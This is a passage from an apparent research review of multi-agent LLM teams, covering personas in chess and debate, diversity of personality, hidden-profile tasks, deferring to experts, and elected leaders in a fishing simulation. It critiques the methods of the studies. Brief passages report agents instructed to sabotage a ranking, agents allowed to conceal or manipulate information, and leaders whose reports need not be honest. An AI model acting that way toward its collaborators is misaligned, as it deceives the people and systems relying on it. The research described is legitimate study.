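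This can be misleading. Suppose that out of 100 conforming agents, 60 were right throughout, 25 were wrong throughout, 5 switched from wrong to right and 10 switched from right to wrong. By the researchers' test, conformity is beneficial, because 65 agents ended up right and 35 ended up wrong. But among the agents that changed their answers, twice as many were harmed as helped. A fairer test would compare only the two groups that switched.

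Both kinds of switch occurred. In one debate among three easy-going agents, an agent with the right answer to a chemistry question gave it up after reading two wrong ones. In another such debate, on a chess question, all three agents arrived at a legal square. The paper connects such cases with groupthink, although the agents may simply have found the arguments convincing.

The study did not measure leadership or conflict resolution. For their analysis of "group dynamics", the researchers recorded whether the majority answer was right at each of four stages, and looked for patterns such as correcting a mistake or wavering. They did not record whose answer the others adopted or how a disagreement ended. They pooled the four mixtures of traits for this analysis because the differences between them were small. They mention leadership and mediation only as possible topics for later simulations.

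### One player with four styles

A more direct test of whether a prompt changes decisions uses single agents and actual chess moves. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* compared a neutral prompt with three personas: aggressive, defensive and "beginner materialist", a novice who cares about winning pieces. The researchers showed the model 199 different positions, each with its legal moves, and made 200 calls per prompt, 800 in total.

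Using separate positions was sensible because the model faced exactly the same board under each prompt. In a full game, one different early move changes every later position, so two games soon have no matching positions to compare.

The personas often changed the moves. The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt 26.0% of the time, the defensive persona 17.0% and the materialist 29.5%. The defensive persona played the best moves overall. Of its moves, 98.5% were legal, and a simple search program rated 70.5% "Best" or "Good". The aggressive persona scored highest on a measure of attacking play but was less accurate than the neutral prompt.

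A persona can apparently change the moves as well as the commentary. The defensive persona departed most from the neutral moves and still scored best. However, the program that rated the moves looked only two turns ahead for each side. An attack that succeeds later than that can look like a mistake, which may have favoured cautious play. Rating the same moves with a full-strength engine would show whether the defensive persona really played better.

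### How often would the neutral prompt disagree with itself?

It is hard to tell whether a 26% match rate is low, because language models often choose differently when asked the same question twice. The 800 calls were spread over four prompts and 199 positions, or about one neutral call per position, so there was no second neutral run to compare with the first.

The missing comparison could make a large difference. Suppose that in some position a model with the neutral prompt plays one move half the time, a second move 30% of the time and a third 20% of the time. The chance that two neutral runs agree is the sum of the squares of these probabilities:

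0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A persona that changed nothing would therefore match the neutral move only 38% of the time in that position. If this rate averaged close to 30% across positions, the aggressive and materialist results could be almost entirely chance, whereas at 90% nearly all the change would come from the prompts. The rate depends partly on the temperature, since a model at temperature 0 would repeat most of its moves.

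If none of the three personas had any effect, however, all three should match the neutral move about equally often. The defensive persona matched it in 34 of 200 cases and the materialist in 59, a gap of roughly three standard errors that chance can't easily explain. At least one of those two prompts very probably changed some moves, but how many is unknown.

A decision might also change because the prompt was reworded, rather than because of the persona. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on the board game Ludo, measured how often a model's decision changed when the same board was described in terms of a grudge, without adding a persona. A similar check would help in chess, where presentation can matter a lot. Kolasani and colleagues played o4-mini at its low setting against an opponent that moved at random, scoring the results so that 50 means as many wins as losses. The model scored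 73.3 when it saw the board as a diagram and 95.0 when it saw the same information in standard chess notation. Each score came from only about 30 games, but the difference is large enough to justify comparing personas with an irrelevant prompt of the same length.

### When the style is an instruction

Playing styles differ from the traits in most team studies because a style directly concerns the choice of move. *LUDOBENCH* gives the model an aggressive persona with the instruction to "prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible". If the model then captures more pieces, it has followed a rule of play, which can be predicted without a theory of personality.

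A more general description may have little effect unless it is turned into such rules. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) used a board game of world conquest to test personas with traits associated with strategic reasoning. The personas improved play only when an intermediate step used a personality questionnaire to translate them into rules of thumb for making decisions. A rule against attacking without a clear advantage helps determine which territory to attack in a way that a trait such as patience doesn't.

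Much of the effect of low agreeableness also disappeared in debates when a shorter prompt named the trait but didn't order the agent to resist changing its mind. This suggests that experiments with chess teams should test "you are disagreeable" and "look for a flaw in every proposed move" as separate conditions. The second instruction could improve a team's moves even if the agent is friendly.

### Chess teams without assigned traits

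To judge whether traits improve a chess team, we need to know how well a team does without them. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 200 chess puzzles from Lichess. They improved the prompts for every method except the plain single call, using the same automatic procedure and maximum budget for each. In their version of debate, two agents answered separately, read each other's answers and revised their own, and then a judge wrote the final answer.

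| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One call, no extra instructions | 29.5% |
| One call, told to reason step by step | 31.0% |
| One answer, then rounds of feedback and revision | 30.7% |
| Debate | 31.9% |
| Three independent answers, then a choice between them | 33.0% |

The last four methods did not differ significantly in chess. Debate solved just under one percentage point more of the puzzles than step-by-step reasoning, but used about three times as many tokens, counting each output token as four input tokens. Choosing from three independent answers did slightly better than debate, much as majority votes did in *Debate or Vote*. A solution had to match the reference move exactly, so this was a much harder test than naming a legal square. The simplest method solved 67.3% of the easiest tenth of the puzzles and 6.2% of the hardest tenth.

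The models differed in ways the averages don't show. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, debate lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 6.5 points, while choosing from three answers raised Gemma's by 12. Gemma may have gained mainly because it answered more often, rather than because it played better chess. It used up its output allowance without answering in 97 of its 200 step-by-step attempts, and with three attempts, at least one is more likely to finish.

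Kolasani and colleagues also tested groups of o4-mini copies in which three or five proposed moves and another chose among them. Three proposers did slightly better than a single copy at the chooser's setting and five did slightly worse, so adding copies brought no significant gain. By contrast, in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four identical agents that deliberated over each move finished a median of 198 centipawns ahead over 20 games, while a single agent finished level.

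Even without assigned personalities, teams can therefore gain a lot or almost nothing from working together. The gain depends on the model, the procedure and perhaps the form of the task, since a puzzle has one required answer, while any sound move is useful in a game.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies shows whether personality changes the move a team finally plays. One has teams with traits but checks only whether moves are legal. Another checks the quality of moves but has no teams, and the team studies that check quality assign no traits.

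Existing chess benchmarks won't fill the gap, because their designers try to keep such influences out. *Game Arena* (2026), which pits models against one another in several games, keeps its prompts as neutral as possible so that results reflect the model's own ability. It also tells models to play their strongest move, because they might otherwise aim for a friendly or entertaining game. A trait experiment needs that instruction in every condition, because an agreeable agent might otherwise interpret agreeableness as letting its opponent win.

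The experiment could use several hundred positions from ordinary games and proceed as follows:

1. Ask each agent for a move on its own, many times, with no trait, with an irrelevant description, and with a trait described in neutral words. The trait description should contain no orders about persuasion or style of play.
2. Form teams of three with no traits, with one shared trait and with mixed traits. Keep the model, the number of calls and the procedure the same, and rotate the speaking order.
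3. Have a strong engine score every agent's first move and the team's final move, and compare the final move with the first-round majority.
4. Repeat the discussions with agents exchanging only moves and no explanations. If a trait's effect disappears, it probably worked through what the agents wrote to one another.

The first step needs a better measure than how often an agent with a trait chooses the same move as one with the neutral prompt. Suppose the neutral agent chooses between two moves 60% and 40% of the time, and a trait makes it always choose the first. Its move then matches a neutral run's 60% of the time, while two neutral runs match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The match rate is higher with the trait even though the trait has changed the agent's behaviour.

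Comparing the trait with itself as well solves this. If N stands for a neutral run, T for a run with the trait and A for how often two independent runs agree, then

D = A(N, N) + A(T, T) − 2A(N, T)

In the example, D = 0.52 + 1 − 1.20 = 0.32. D equals the sum of (p − q)² over all moves, where p is a move's probability without the trait and q is its probability with the trait. D is zero only when the trait leaves every probability unchanged, so ordinary randomness doesn't count as an effect.

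D can also be calculated for the team's final move, using whole teams in place of single agents. A trait given to one member could have a large D when that agent chooses alone but a D near zero for the team, because the other two members can outvote it.

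## Whether mixed teams decide better than uniform ones

Designers who mix personalities usually hope the team will make better decisions. Agents that make different mistakes can outvote one another's errors, and agents that know different facts can pool them. Different temperaments might also improve the discussion, for example if one agent raises doubts and another brings the talk to a close. Only this last benefit depends on personality, so a mixed team can decide better than a uniform one for reasons that have little to do with its members' personalities.

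Variety also has drawbacks. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) describes two competing effects that diversity may have on human teams: it may widen the range of ideas, or it may cause more conflict.

### What studies of human teams found

Psychologists measure a team's personality by the average of each trait and by its variability, or how much the members' scores differ. A team that scores 3, 3 and 3 for conscientiousness has the same average as one that scores 1, 3 and 5, but only the second team is mixed.

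Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Team Performance*, pooled correlations from up to 527 teams, most of which a supervisor or instructor had rated:

| Trait | Correlation of average with performance | Correlation of variability with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
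| Openness | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Only the results for agreeableness and conscientiousness were significant, and for both traits the more uniform teams did better. Even these effects are small, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the differences in performance. Teams with a high average on either trait also tended to vary less on it, so the more varied teams may have done worse partly because their averages were lower.

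Han, Krieger and colleagues (not the group that wrote *The Personality Illusion*) updated the analysis in 2024 with 45 studies and 3,331 teams. *Not Birds of a Feather*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that the effects were smaller than in the earlier analysis. The largest correlation with performance was 0.10, for average conscientiousness, and the correlation for agreeableness was 0.08. Variability in personality within a team was mostly unrelated to performance, although a mix of more and less open members helped with creative tasks.

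Personality has even less effect in the human teams that most resemble teams of agents. Peeters and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between average agreeableness and performance in professional teams, most of which had worked together for a year or more. In student teams, which met for a single project, the correlation was 0.02. For average conscientiousness, the correlations were 0.42 in professional teams and 0.00 in student teams. Similarly, *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007) reports negligible effects of personality in laboratory teams. A group of agents that exchanges messages for four rounds and then disbands is much closer to a laboratory team than to a professional one. If agents behaved like people, their average personality should hardly matter in most of these experiments.

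*Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (Qu, 2024) found that cognitive ability was the most robust predictor of a team's performance. Any test of mixed personalities therefore has to check that the mixed team doesn't also have higher cognitive ability.

### Thirty-two personalities, ranked by ability

In *The Power of Personality*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to account for ability when they formed their teams. They set each Big Five trait to high or low, which gave 32 profiles, and had an agent with each profile answer questions from five tests of knowledge and reasoning. All the agents ran on GLM-4-Flash. The best profile (calm, agreeable, conscientious, reserved and open) averaged 72.9% correct. The worst, neurotic and low on the other four traits, averaged 68.1%.

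The gap may be due as much to the wording of the prompts as to temperament. The prompts used items from a personality questionnaire. Those for high openness include "Am quick to understand things", and those for low openness include having difficulty understanding abstract ideas. These items describe ability, so it isn't surprising that openness was associated with higher scores.

Duan and colleagues then built eight teams of three from profiles at different points in the ranking. This table gives each team's average over the five tests:

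| Members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best profile and two different middling ones | 77.1% |
| Three different strong profiles | 77.1% |
| Three copies of the best profile | 76.8% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak profile | 76.7% |
| The best profile and two weaker ones | 76.5% |
| Three different middling profiles | 75.2% |
| Three different weak profiles | 74.8% |
| Three copies of the worst profile | 72.9% |

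They conclude that variety helps when members have similar ability, and give two comparisons. In the first, a team of different strong profiles beat copies of the best one by 0.3 points. The comparison is fair, since the uniform team had, if anything, the abler members, but the gain is tiny. In the second, three different middling profiles beat three copies of the worst by 2.3 points. However, the mixed team's members had scored about 3.2 points higher when working alone, so ability could account for the whole difference.

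A clearer pattern is that all five teams with the best profile scored between 76.5% and 77.1%, whether uniform or mixed, while the three without it scored at most 75.2%. One good member may have been enough to improve the others' answers. Eight teams are too few to be sure, and the scores don't quite measure a joint decision, because Duan and colleagues marked each member's answer after the discussion instead of asking the team for a single answer.

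The creative tasks used teams of four, with profiles grouped by how creative each had been alone, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results from 1 to 10. The clearest comparison is between a team of four agents high on all five traits and a mixed team with two agents low on conscientiousness. The mixed team scored higher for originality (5.41 against 5.17) and detail (8.50 against 8.10) when listing things that fit a description, but the two teams scored almost the same when thinking of new uses for an object. Mixing very creative profiles with uncreative ones didn't help.

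The low-conscientiousness profile was slightly more original at the listing task on its own (4.24 against 4.12), but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gain. The scoring is a likelier explanation, because Duan and colleagues combined all four members' answers and rated them as a single text. A mixed team could score higher because its lists overlap less, even if the discussion didn't improve any agent's answers. Combining four separately written answers and scoring them the same way would show whether the discussion contributed.

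### Different backgrounds, and what agents report about their teams

In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) varied agents' demographic background (gender, age group, ethnicity and occupation) instead of personality. They tested teams on questions about common sense, multi-step reasoning, social situations and veiled hate speech. The agents ran on four small open models.

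The researchers also compared two team structures. In a flat team, three, five or seven agents debated and then voted. In a hierarchical team, a leader sent instructions to the others, read their answers and decided alone. Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The size of their lead is uncertain, because the published accuracies imply an average of about 8 points while the paper's statistical test gives 5.3. The lead may also come partly from voting instead of letting one agent decide.

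Adding demographic personas lowered the accuracy of flat teams by 1.35 points on average and of hierarchical teams by 0.3, though personas helped flat teams spot hate speech and hierarchical teams answer social questions. But this compares teams with personas to teams without them, so it is weak evidence about the effect of variety. Muralidharan and colleagues compared more and less varied teams that all had personas, and found that the effect of variety depended on the task. On common-sense questions, flat teams did slightly better as their members became more varied. Personas may lower accuracy, perhaps by distracting small models from the question, and variety may recover a little of the loss.

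The agents also answered questions about their team before and after the task, as people do in studies of teamwork, but their answers were a poor guide to results. Members of hierarchical teams expressed more confidence in their team than members of flat teams did, although hierarchical teams were usually less accurate. Among flat teams, agents in more demographically varied teams reported a stronger sense of having contributed, but their teams were less accurate.

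A conversation between varied agents can evidently look better than its result, even to an outside judge. GPT-4o gave flat teams with varied personas higher marks for teamwork, reasoning and confidence in the answer than flat teams without them. Its marks correlated at only 0.42 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other exactly only a third of the time.

### When each member holds a piece of the answer

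Variety of knowledge is more obviously useful, because it lets a team reach answers that no member could reach alone. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one are scattered among the members. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985, according to *Consilience* (2026).

Suppose three agents have to choose a site for a clinic, and every advantage counts equally. All three know that the north site is cheap and close to a station. The south site has parking, a lift and room to expand, but each agent knows only one of these facts. Each therefore knows of two advantages for the north and one for the south, and prefers the north. Together they know of three advantages for the south, so it is the better choice.

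All three agents would vote for the wrong site before discussion, so the first-round majority, which is hard to beat on ordinary questions, is bound to fail here. If the team chooses correctly for the right reasons, the discussion must have led it to that choice.

Discussion easily goes wrong, too, because a shared fact has more chances to come up. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with a probability of one half, the chance that somebody mentions a given shared fact is

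1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

A fact known to one agent comes up 50% of the time, and all three such facts come up in one conversation in eight. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* also describes, found the same bias in human groups, which talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones and solved hidden profiles less often than groups whose members had all the facts.

Agents have similar difficulty. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found consistent failures in their first tests, then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Some tasks come from published experiments on people, and others were generated automatically. Each agent gets the shared facts plus a private clue.

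*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for one classic task, choosing a student body president. Four agents rank four candidates, and each agent has hidden information about one of them. The error is the total number of places the candidates are out of position, from 0 to 8. Teams averaged an error of 5.03, about the same as the 5 expected from a random order. A single agent with all the information averaged 2.60.

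When the researchers told the agents which teammate knew about which candidate, the error fell to 3.80. That fits one explanation of hidden profiles, that members don't know whom to ask. These teams ran on two older, inexpensive models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models may do better.

### Finding the expert and deferring to it

Pappu and colleagues were mainly interested in teams where one member knows more than the rest. They used the election task and two survival exercises, in which a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One of the four agents received the official experts' reasoning. The agents spoke in random order for four rounds, then each gave a final ranking and the majority decided.

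A team can fall short of its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows and still doesn't follow. To separate these, the researchers ran the teams with and without an announcement of who the expert was:

failure to find the expert = error without the announcement − error with it

failure to defer = error with the announcement − error of the expert alone

| Task | Team, no announcement | Team, expert announced | Expert alone | Failure to find | Failure to defer |
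|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Election | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In the survival tasks, nearly all of the shortfall came from teams failing to defer to their expert. In the election task, the causes were more evenly balanced, perhaps because the shared facts point to the wrong answer and make the expert look mistaken. Pappu and colleagues didn't test human teams, but they contrast their results with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

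A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one moon discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater was of little use and declined to move it up the list. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse in the moon and election tasks when their members made more of these compromises, and better when they deferred more. These are correlations, but they make sense for rankings, where a halfway position is always available.

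When all four agents had the expert's information, the team did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. The voting rule may have contributed. With 15 items to rank, four agents can easily finish with four slightly different lists. The researchers broke ties at random, which would pick the expert's list only one time in four. The team of four experts wouldn't reveal this flaw, since any of their lists would be good. Scoring an average of the final rankings, or the expert's own final ranking, would show how much the voting rule lowered the team's score.

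The shortfall also grew with team size, from two agents to four and eight. But Pappu and colleagues found that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage, possibly because its teammates diluted its views as they had the expert's. By contrast, a single disagreeable agent had often set back research and coding teams, where members build on one another's work.

Better instructions closed much of the gap. An automatic procedure for improving prompts cut the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert. The best prompt told the other agents to copy the expert exactly. Pappu and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation is the bottleneck, since that prompt in effect removed it. The result is also evidence that agents can defer when told to bluntly enough.

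### Mixed models on ordinary questions

In a further experiment, Pappu and colleagues built teams from four different models of unequal strength, so the agents really did differ in what they knew. They gave the teams 100 questions from each of five tests. The "expert" here was whichever model did best on each question, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the answers.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, no announcement | Team, expert announced | Best single model | At least one model right |
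|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

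Teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below the last column, the share of questions that at least one model got right. For Humanity's Last Exam, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5 = 41.1%. These percentages come from teams that were not told who the expert was. With the expert announced, the shortfall on that test was 24.2%. The paper's headline claim is therefore wrong to present the 6.3% to 41.1% range as the shortfall from a team's best member, and to say that it holds even when teams know who the expert is.

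The last column is hard to match because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but the team could not reliably tell which one through discussion. Teams without an announcement scored within two points of the best single model on four tests and fell well short only in mathematics. Teams with the announcement beat the best model on four tests and nearly matched it on the fifth.

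These teams also beat a vote without discussion on all five tests, by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In *Debate or Vote*, where all the agents in a team ran on the same model, voting did better than debate. Discussion could plausibly help more when the models differ, because a strong model can persuade three weaker ones that would otherwise outvote it, as strong agents often did in sequential debates. With only 100 questions per test, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

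So mixing models gave teams differences to discuss, but an unaided team still did no better than its best model alone. A mixed team makes most sense when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

### Whom agents choose to work with

If agents recruit their own teammates, their preferences will determine which mixes of personalities occur in practice. Wang and colleagues offered an agent six possible partners for a task, each described in two sentences. Five were high on one Big Five trait and one was balanced. The agent read that all six were equally capable and differed only in personality. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

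Across 150 choices, agents without a personality picked the conscientious partner 69% of the time, the open one 22% and the neurotic one 9%. They never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partner. They chose the open partner for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly every planning task, but chose the neurotic one for 37% of analytical tasks, usually because they expected it to notice flaws.

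In another 225 choices, the choosing agents had personalities of their own. They chose a partner with the same personality only 11% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance, whereas people tend to associate with others like themselves. Some of this follows from the task, since an agreeable agent that always wants an open partner for creative work won't choose another agreeable one. The conscientious agents are better evidence that agents prefer partners unlike themselves, because they picked a conscientious partner 29% of the time, compared with 69% for agents without a personality. They often explained that a watchful or inventive partner would supply what they lacked.

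Wang and colleagues describe these choices as out of line with the human evidence that agreeableness helps teams. Agreeableness does help in the 2006 figures, but the effect nearly vanishes in the 2024 update and in short-lived teams. The agreeable partner was also described as "reluctant to voice disagreement", a sensible reason to avoid it when accuracy matters.

Evidence from agents is a better standard, but it is divided. Duan and colleagues found that openness and conscientiousness went with higher accuracy, which supports the most popular choices. Neuroticism went with lower accuracy, so the study doesn't support choosing a neurotic analyst. In *Agents with Feelings?*, however, highly conscientious coding teams did slightly worse, and fearful reviewers more often objected to correct code. Wang and colleagues didn't have the chosen pairs do the work, so nobody knows whether agents choose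 well. Agents may simply favour partners whose descriptions share words with the task.

### How to separate the kinds of variety

To isolate the effect of mixing personalities, an experiment has to compare each mixed team with uniform teams made from the same profiles. For profiles A, B and C, the gain from variety is

V = score(A, B, C) − [score(A, A, A) + score(B, B, B) + score(C, C, C)] / 3

Suppose the uniform teams score 80, 70 and 60, and the mixed team scores 74. Then V is 74 − 70 = 4, so mixing helped, but a designer who knew the scores would still use three copies of A. Duan and colleagues ran uniform teams for only their best and worst profiles, so their closed-task results aren't enough to calculate V for any mixed team.

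Applying the same calculation to the first-round majority vote gives the gain from voting on varied answers. Subtracting that from the gain in final answers shows how much variety helped through discussion. A mixed team of cautious and inventive agents might gain a lot from the vote and nothing from discussion, in which case the agents wouldn't need to talk.

Experiments should vary what the agents know and which models they run on independently of their personalities. Each set of personalities would face every problem twice, once with all the facts in every agent's instructions and once as a hidden profile, with some facts given only to individual agents. Both versions would be run on a single model and on a mixture of models. The private facts and the models must rotate among the personalities, because otherwise the sceptic might look valuable only because it held the decisive fact.

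Hidden profiles also let researchers follow each clue through the conversation and record whether its owner mentioned it, whether anyone took it up, and whether the final answer used it. An extraverted agent might mention more clues, and an agreeable one might abandon its own too soon, but a score for the final decision alone would not show either effect.

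## Whether leaders emerge, whom agents choose and whether leaders help

A team of agents often fails to follow its best-informed member, even when it knows who that is. Human groups often deal with this by having a leader, and researchers have tried the same with agents. Most of the experiments below use elected or appointed leaders, so they can show whether leaders help but not whether leaders emerge on their own.

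### Whom people see as leaders

Psychologists often measure who emerges as a leader by asking group members whom they regard as leaders. In *Leadership as an emergent group process* (2013), 41 students on a three-month study-abroad programme worked intensively in groups and nominated leaders three times. Students who were more extraverted, open or conscientious received more nominations, both as task leaders (who organise the work) and as relationship leaders (who help people get on). More agreeable students received more nominations only as relationship leaders.

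The followers' traits mattered too. Conscientious students were more likely to follow task leaders, and students tended to nominate people whose agreeableness differed from their own. The study covered one small network of students, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

People can become leaders for reasons other than being good for the group. *Leader emergence* (2008) reports three studies of four-person discussions without an appointed leader. In all three, more narcissistic people were more likely to emerge as leaders. In two of them, the part of narcissism concerned with power predicted who emerged even after the researchers controlled for sex, self-esteem and the Big Five personality traits.

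If agents behaved like people, an extraversion prompt should make teammates more likely to regard an agent as their leader. In debates, extraversion prompts did not make agents more influential, but prompts for low agreeableness did. However, an agent can influence an answer without being chosen as leader. A closer comparison would have agents with different personality prompts work together on several tasks and then name their leader.

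### Household teams in 2024

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of leadership among agents. Teams of three prepared afternoon tea in a virtual home by finding items such as chocolate and juice and carrying them to a table. Each agent saw only the room it was in, and the agents could exchange messages before each action. They ran on older models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

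Teams without a leader often repeated themselves and interrupted one another's work. In a team that mixed the two models, roughly half of the messages fell under "leadership and assistance", a broad category that covers assigning tasks, correcting others and asking for help. Fewer than 10% of the messages asked for guidance. Still, the agents all seem to have given directions while rarely asking for them.

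When the researchers named a leader in one sentence of the instructions, more than 60% of that agent's messages fell into the leadership category, and the other agents gave fewer directions and shared more information. The message counts for leaderless teams give no sign of an unappointed leader, but they can't rule one out because they don't show whose directions the others followed.

An appointed leader also made teams somewhat faster:

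| Team | Reduction in time with an appointed leader | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | 9.8% | below 0.05 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 5.3% | 0.20 |
| One GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 agents | 9.6% | 0.08 |

The one significant result depends on a one-sided test, which checks only whether leaders help. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.095. The evidence that leaders helped these teams is therefore suggestive at best.

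Guo and colleagues then let GPT-4 agents elect a leader and hold a new election about every nine steps. GPT-3.5 agents ignored the request to vote. The GPT-4 agents often voted for someone else. One reasoned that a teammate should lead because it had just found a necessary item, but the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a vote had a sensible reason. Teams with elections finished faster than teams with a fixed leader, again on a one-sided test, but they exchanged far more text. Rotation alone might explain the gain, since it keeps a team from being stuck with a leader who is in the wrong room. Choosing a new leader at random every nine steps would test this.

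### Electing someone to manage a lake

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied elections on a larger scale with a simulation called AgentElect. A group of agents fishes in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent wants a large catch, but if the stock falls below a minimum, such as 5 tons, the lake is finished and so is the game. The game lasts at most six cycles, each with these steps:

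1. Four candidates each write a policy for managing the lake.
2. The remaining agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads for that cycle.
3. Every agent, including the candidates, privately decides how much to catch.
4. The leader sees what everyone really caught, writes a report and opens a discussion. The report doesn't have to be honest.
5. The remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the limit of 100 tons.

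Suppose the lake is full at 100 tons and the fish left after each cycle's catch double. The group can then take 50 tons, or 6.25 tons for each of eight agents, because the remaining 50 will grow back to 100. A group that takes everything in the first cycle catches 100 tons in total, while one that leaves enough fish to regrow can catch far more over six cycles.

The candidates' personas differ in social value orientation, a measure of how much someone cares about other people's outcomes relative to their own. It takes the form of an angle, θ. One way to write it is

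value = cos θ × (own outcome) + sin θ × (average outcome of the others)

At 0° only one's own outcome counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only other people's outcomes count. Below 0°, other people's losses count as a gain. Faulkner and colleagues used four ranges: competitive (−45° to about −12°), individualistic (up to about 22°), prosocial (up to about 57°) and altruistic (up to 90°). Candidates' instructions give their angle and explain the four types in words, so they don't have to calculate anything. The instructions also tell candidates to keep their own type secret. Voters aren't assigned an angle or type.

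The researchers compared groups with elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leader. They ran groups of eight agents on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups of 20 on GPT-4.1. One version of the instructions asked agents to be honest, and another allowed them to conceal or manipulate information. This gave eight settings, each with ten runs per leadership condition.

They report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer, but averaging the eight settings in their results tables gives smaller gains of about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. The benefit also varied a lot across settings, and in two of them groups with elected leaders survived no longer than leaderless ones.

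This table shows the results for two of the models with honest agents in groups of eight:

| Leader | GPT-4o: total catch | GPT-4o: cycles survived | Gemini: total catch | Gemini: cycles survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 114 | 5.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 222 | 5.5 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 213 | 6.0 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 224 | 6.0 |
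| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 213 | 5.7 |

Without leaders, groups of GPT-4o agents overfished and the fish stock collapsed, while groups of Gemini agents preserved the stock but caught only about half as much as they could have. An agreed policy could help with both problems by limiting the GPT-4o agents' catch and encouraging the Gemini agents to fish more.

The election itself seems to be less important. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught more, on average, than groups with elected leaders in seven of the eight settings. Elected leaders beat the average fixed leader by a reported 16.7%, but the fixed-leader average includes competitive leaders, whose groups nearly always emptied the lake at once. Faulkner and colleagues point out that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader, but a designer who can appoint a prosocial agent has less need for elections.

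The comparison between elected leaders and no leaders also has a problem, because the four agents with special personas are only in the groups with elections. These agents fish like everyone else, and the altruistic ones take very little for themselves, which saves fish whether or not anyone follows their policies. A better control would keep the same eight agents and choose the winning policy by lottery. Comparing the lottery with an election would show the value of voting, and comparing the lottery with the same agents under no policy would show the value of having a leader.

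### Who wins the elections

Voters favoured candidates who cared about the group. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial and altruistic candidates dominated, with three to four votes per cycle, while competitive candidates often got none. Among Gemini agents, however, individualistic candidates sometimes did well, particularly when agents were free to deceive.

Faulkner and colleagues call this voter rationality because the lake tended to survive better when group-minded candidates received more votes. The voters identified useful leaders using only what the candidates had written and what they themselves remembered of earlier cycles. But models trained to be helpful may just prefer cooperative language. The researchers could test this by pairing a destructive policy with a generous-sounding introduction and a sound policy with a blunt one, to see which candidate wins.

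Losing candidates stayed involved in the discussion. The researchers counted how often other agents mentioned each candidate or nominated it to speak next. With one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. These counts don't quite support the paper's claim that influence was widely spread, because an agent that everyone criticises for overfishing also gets many mentions. A better measure of a candidate's influence would be whether other agents changed their catch after it spoke.

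### When selfish leaders did better

Another game gave nearly the opposite result. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) had agents play Port of Mars, in which five settlers share a base on Mars. In each round, players divide their time between maintaining the base and collecting resources to earn their own points. Accidents and wear damage the base, and if its health reaches zero, everybody loses. All the agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

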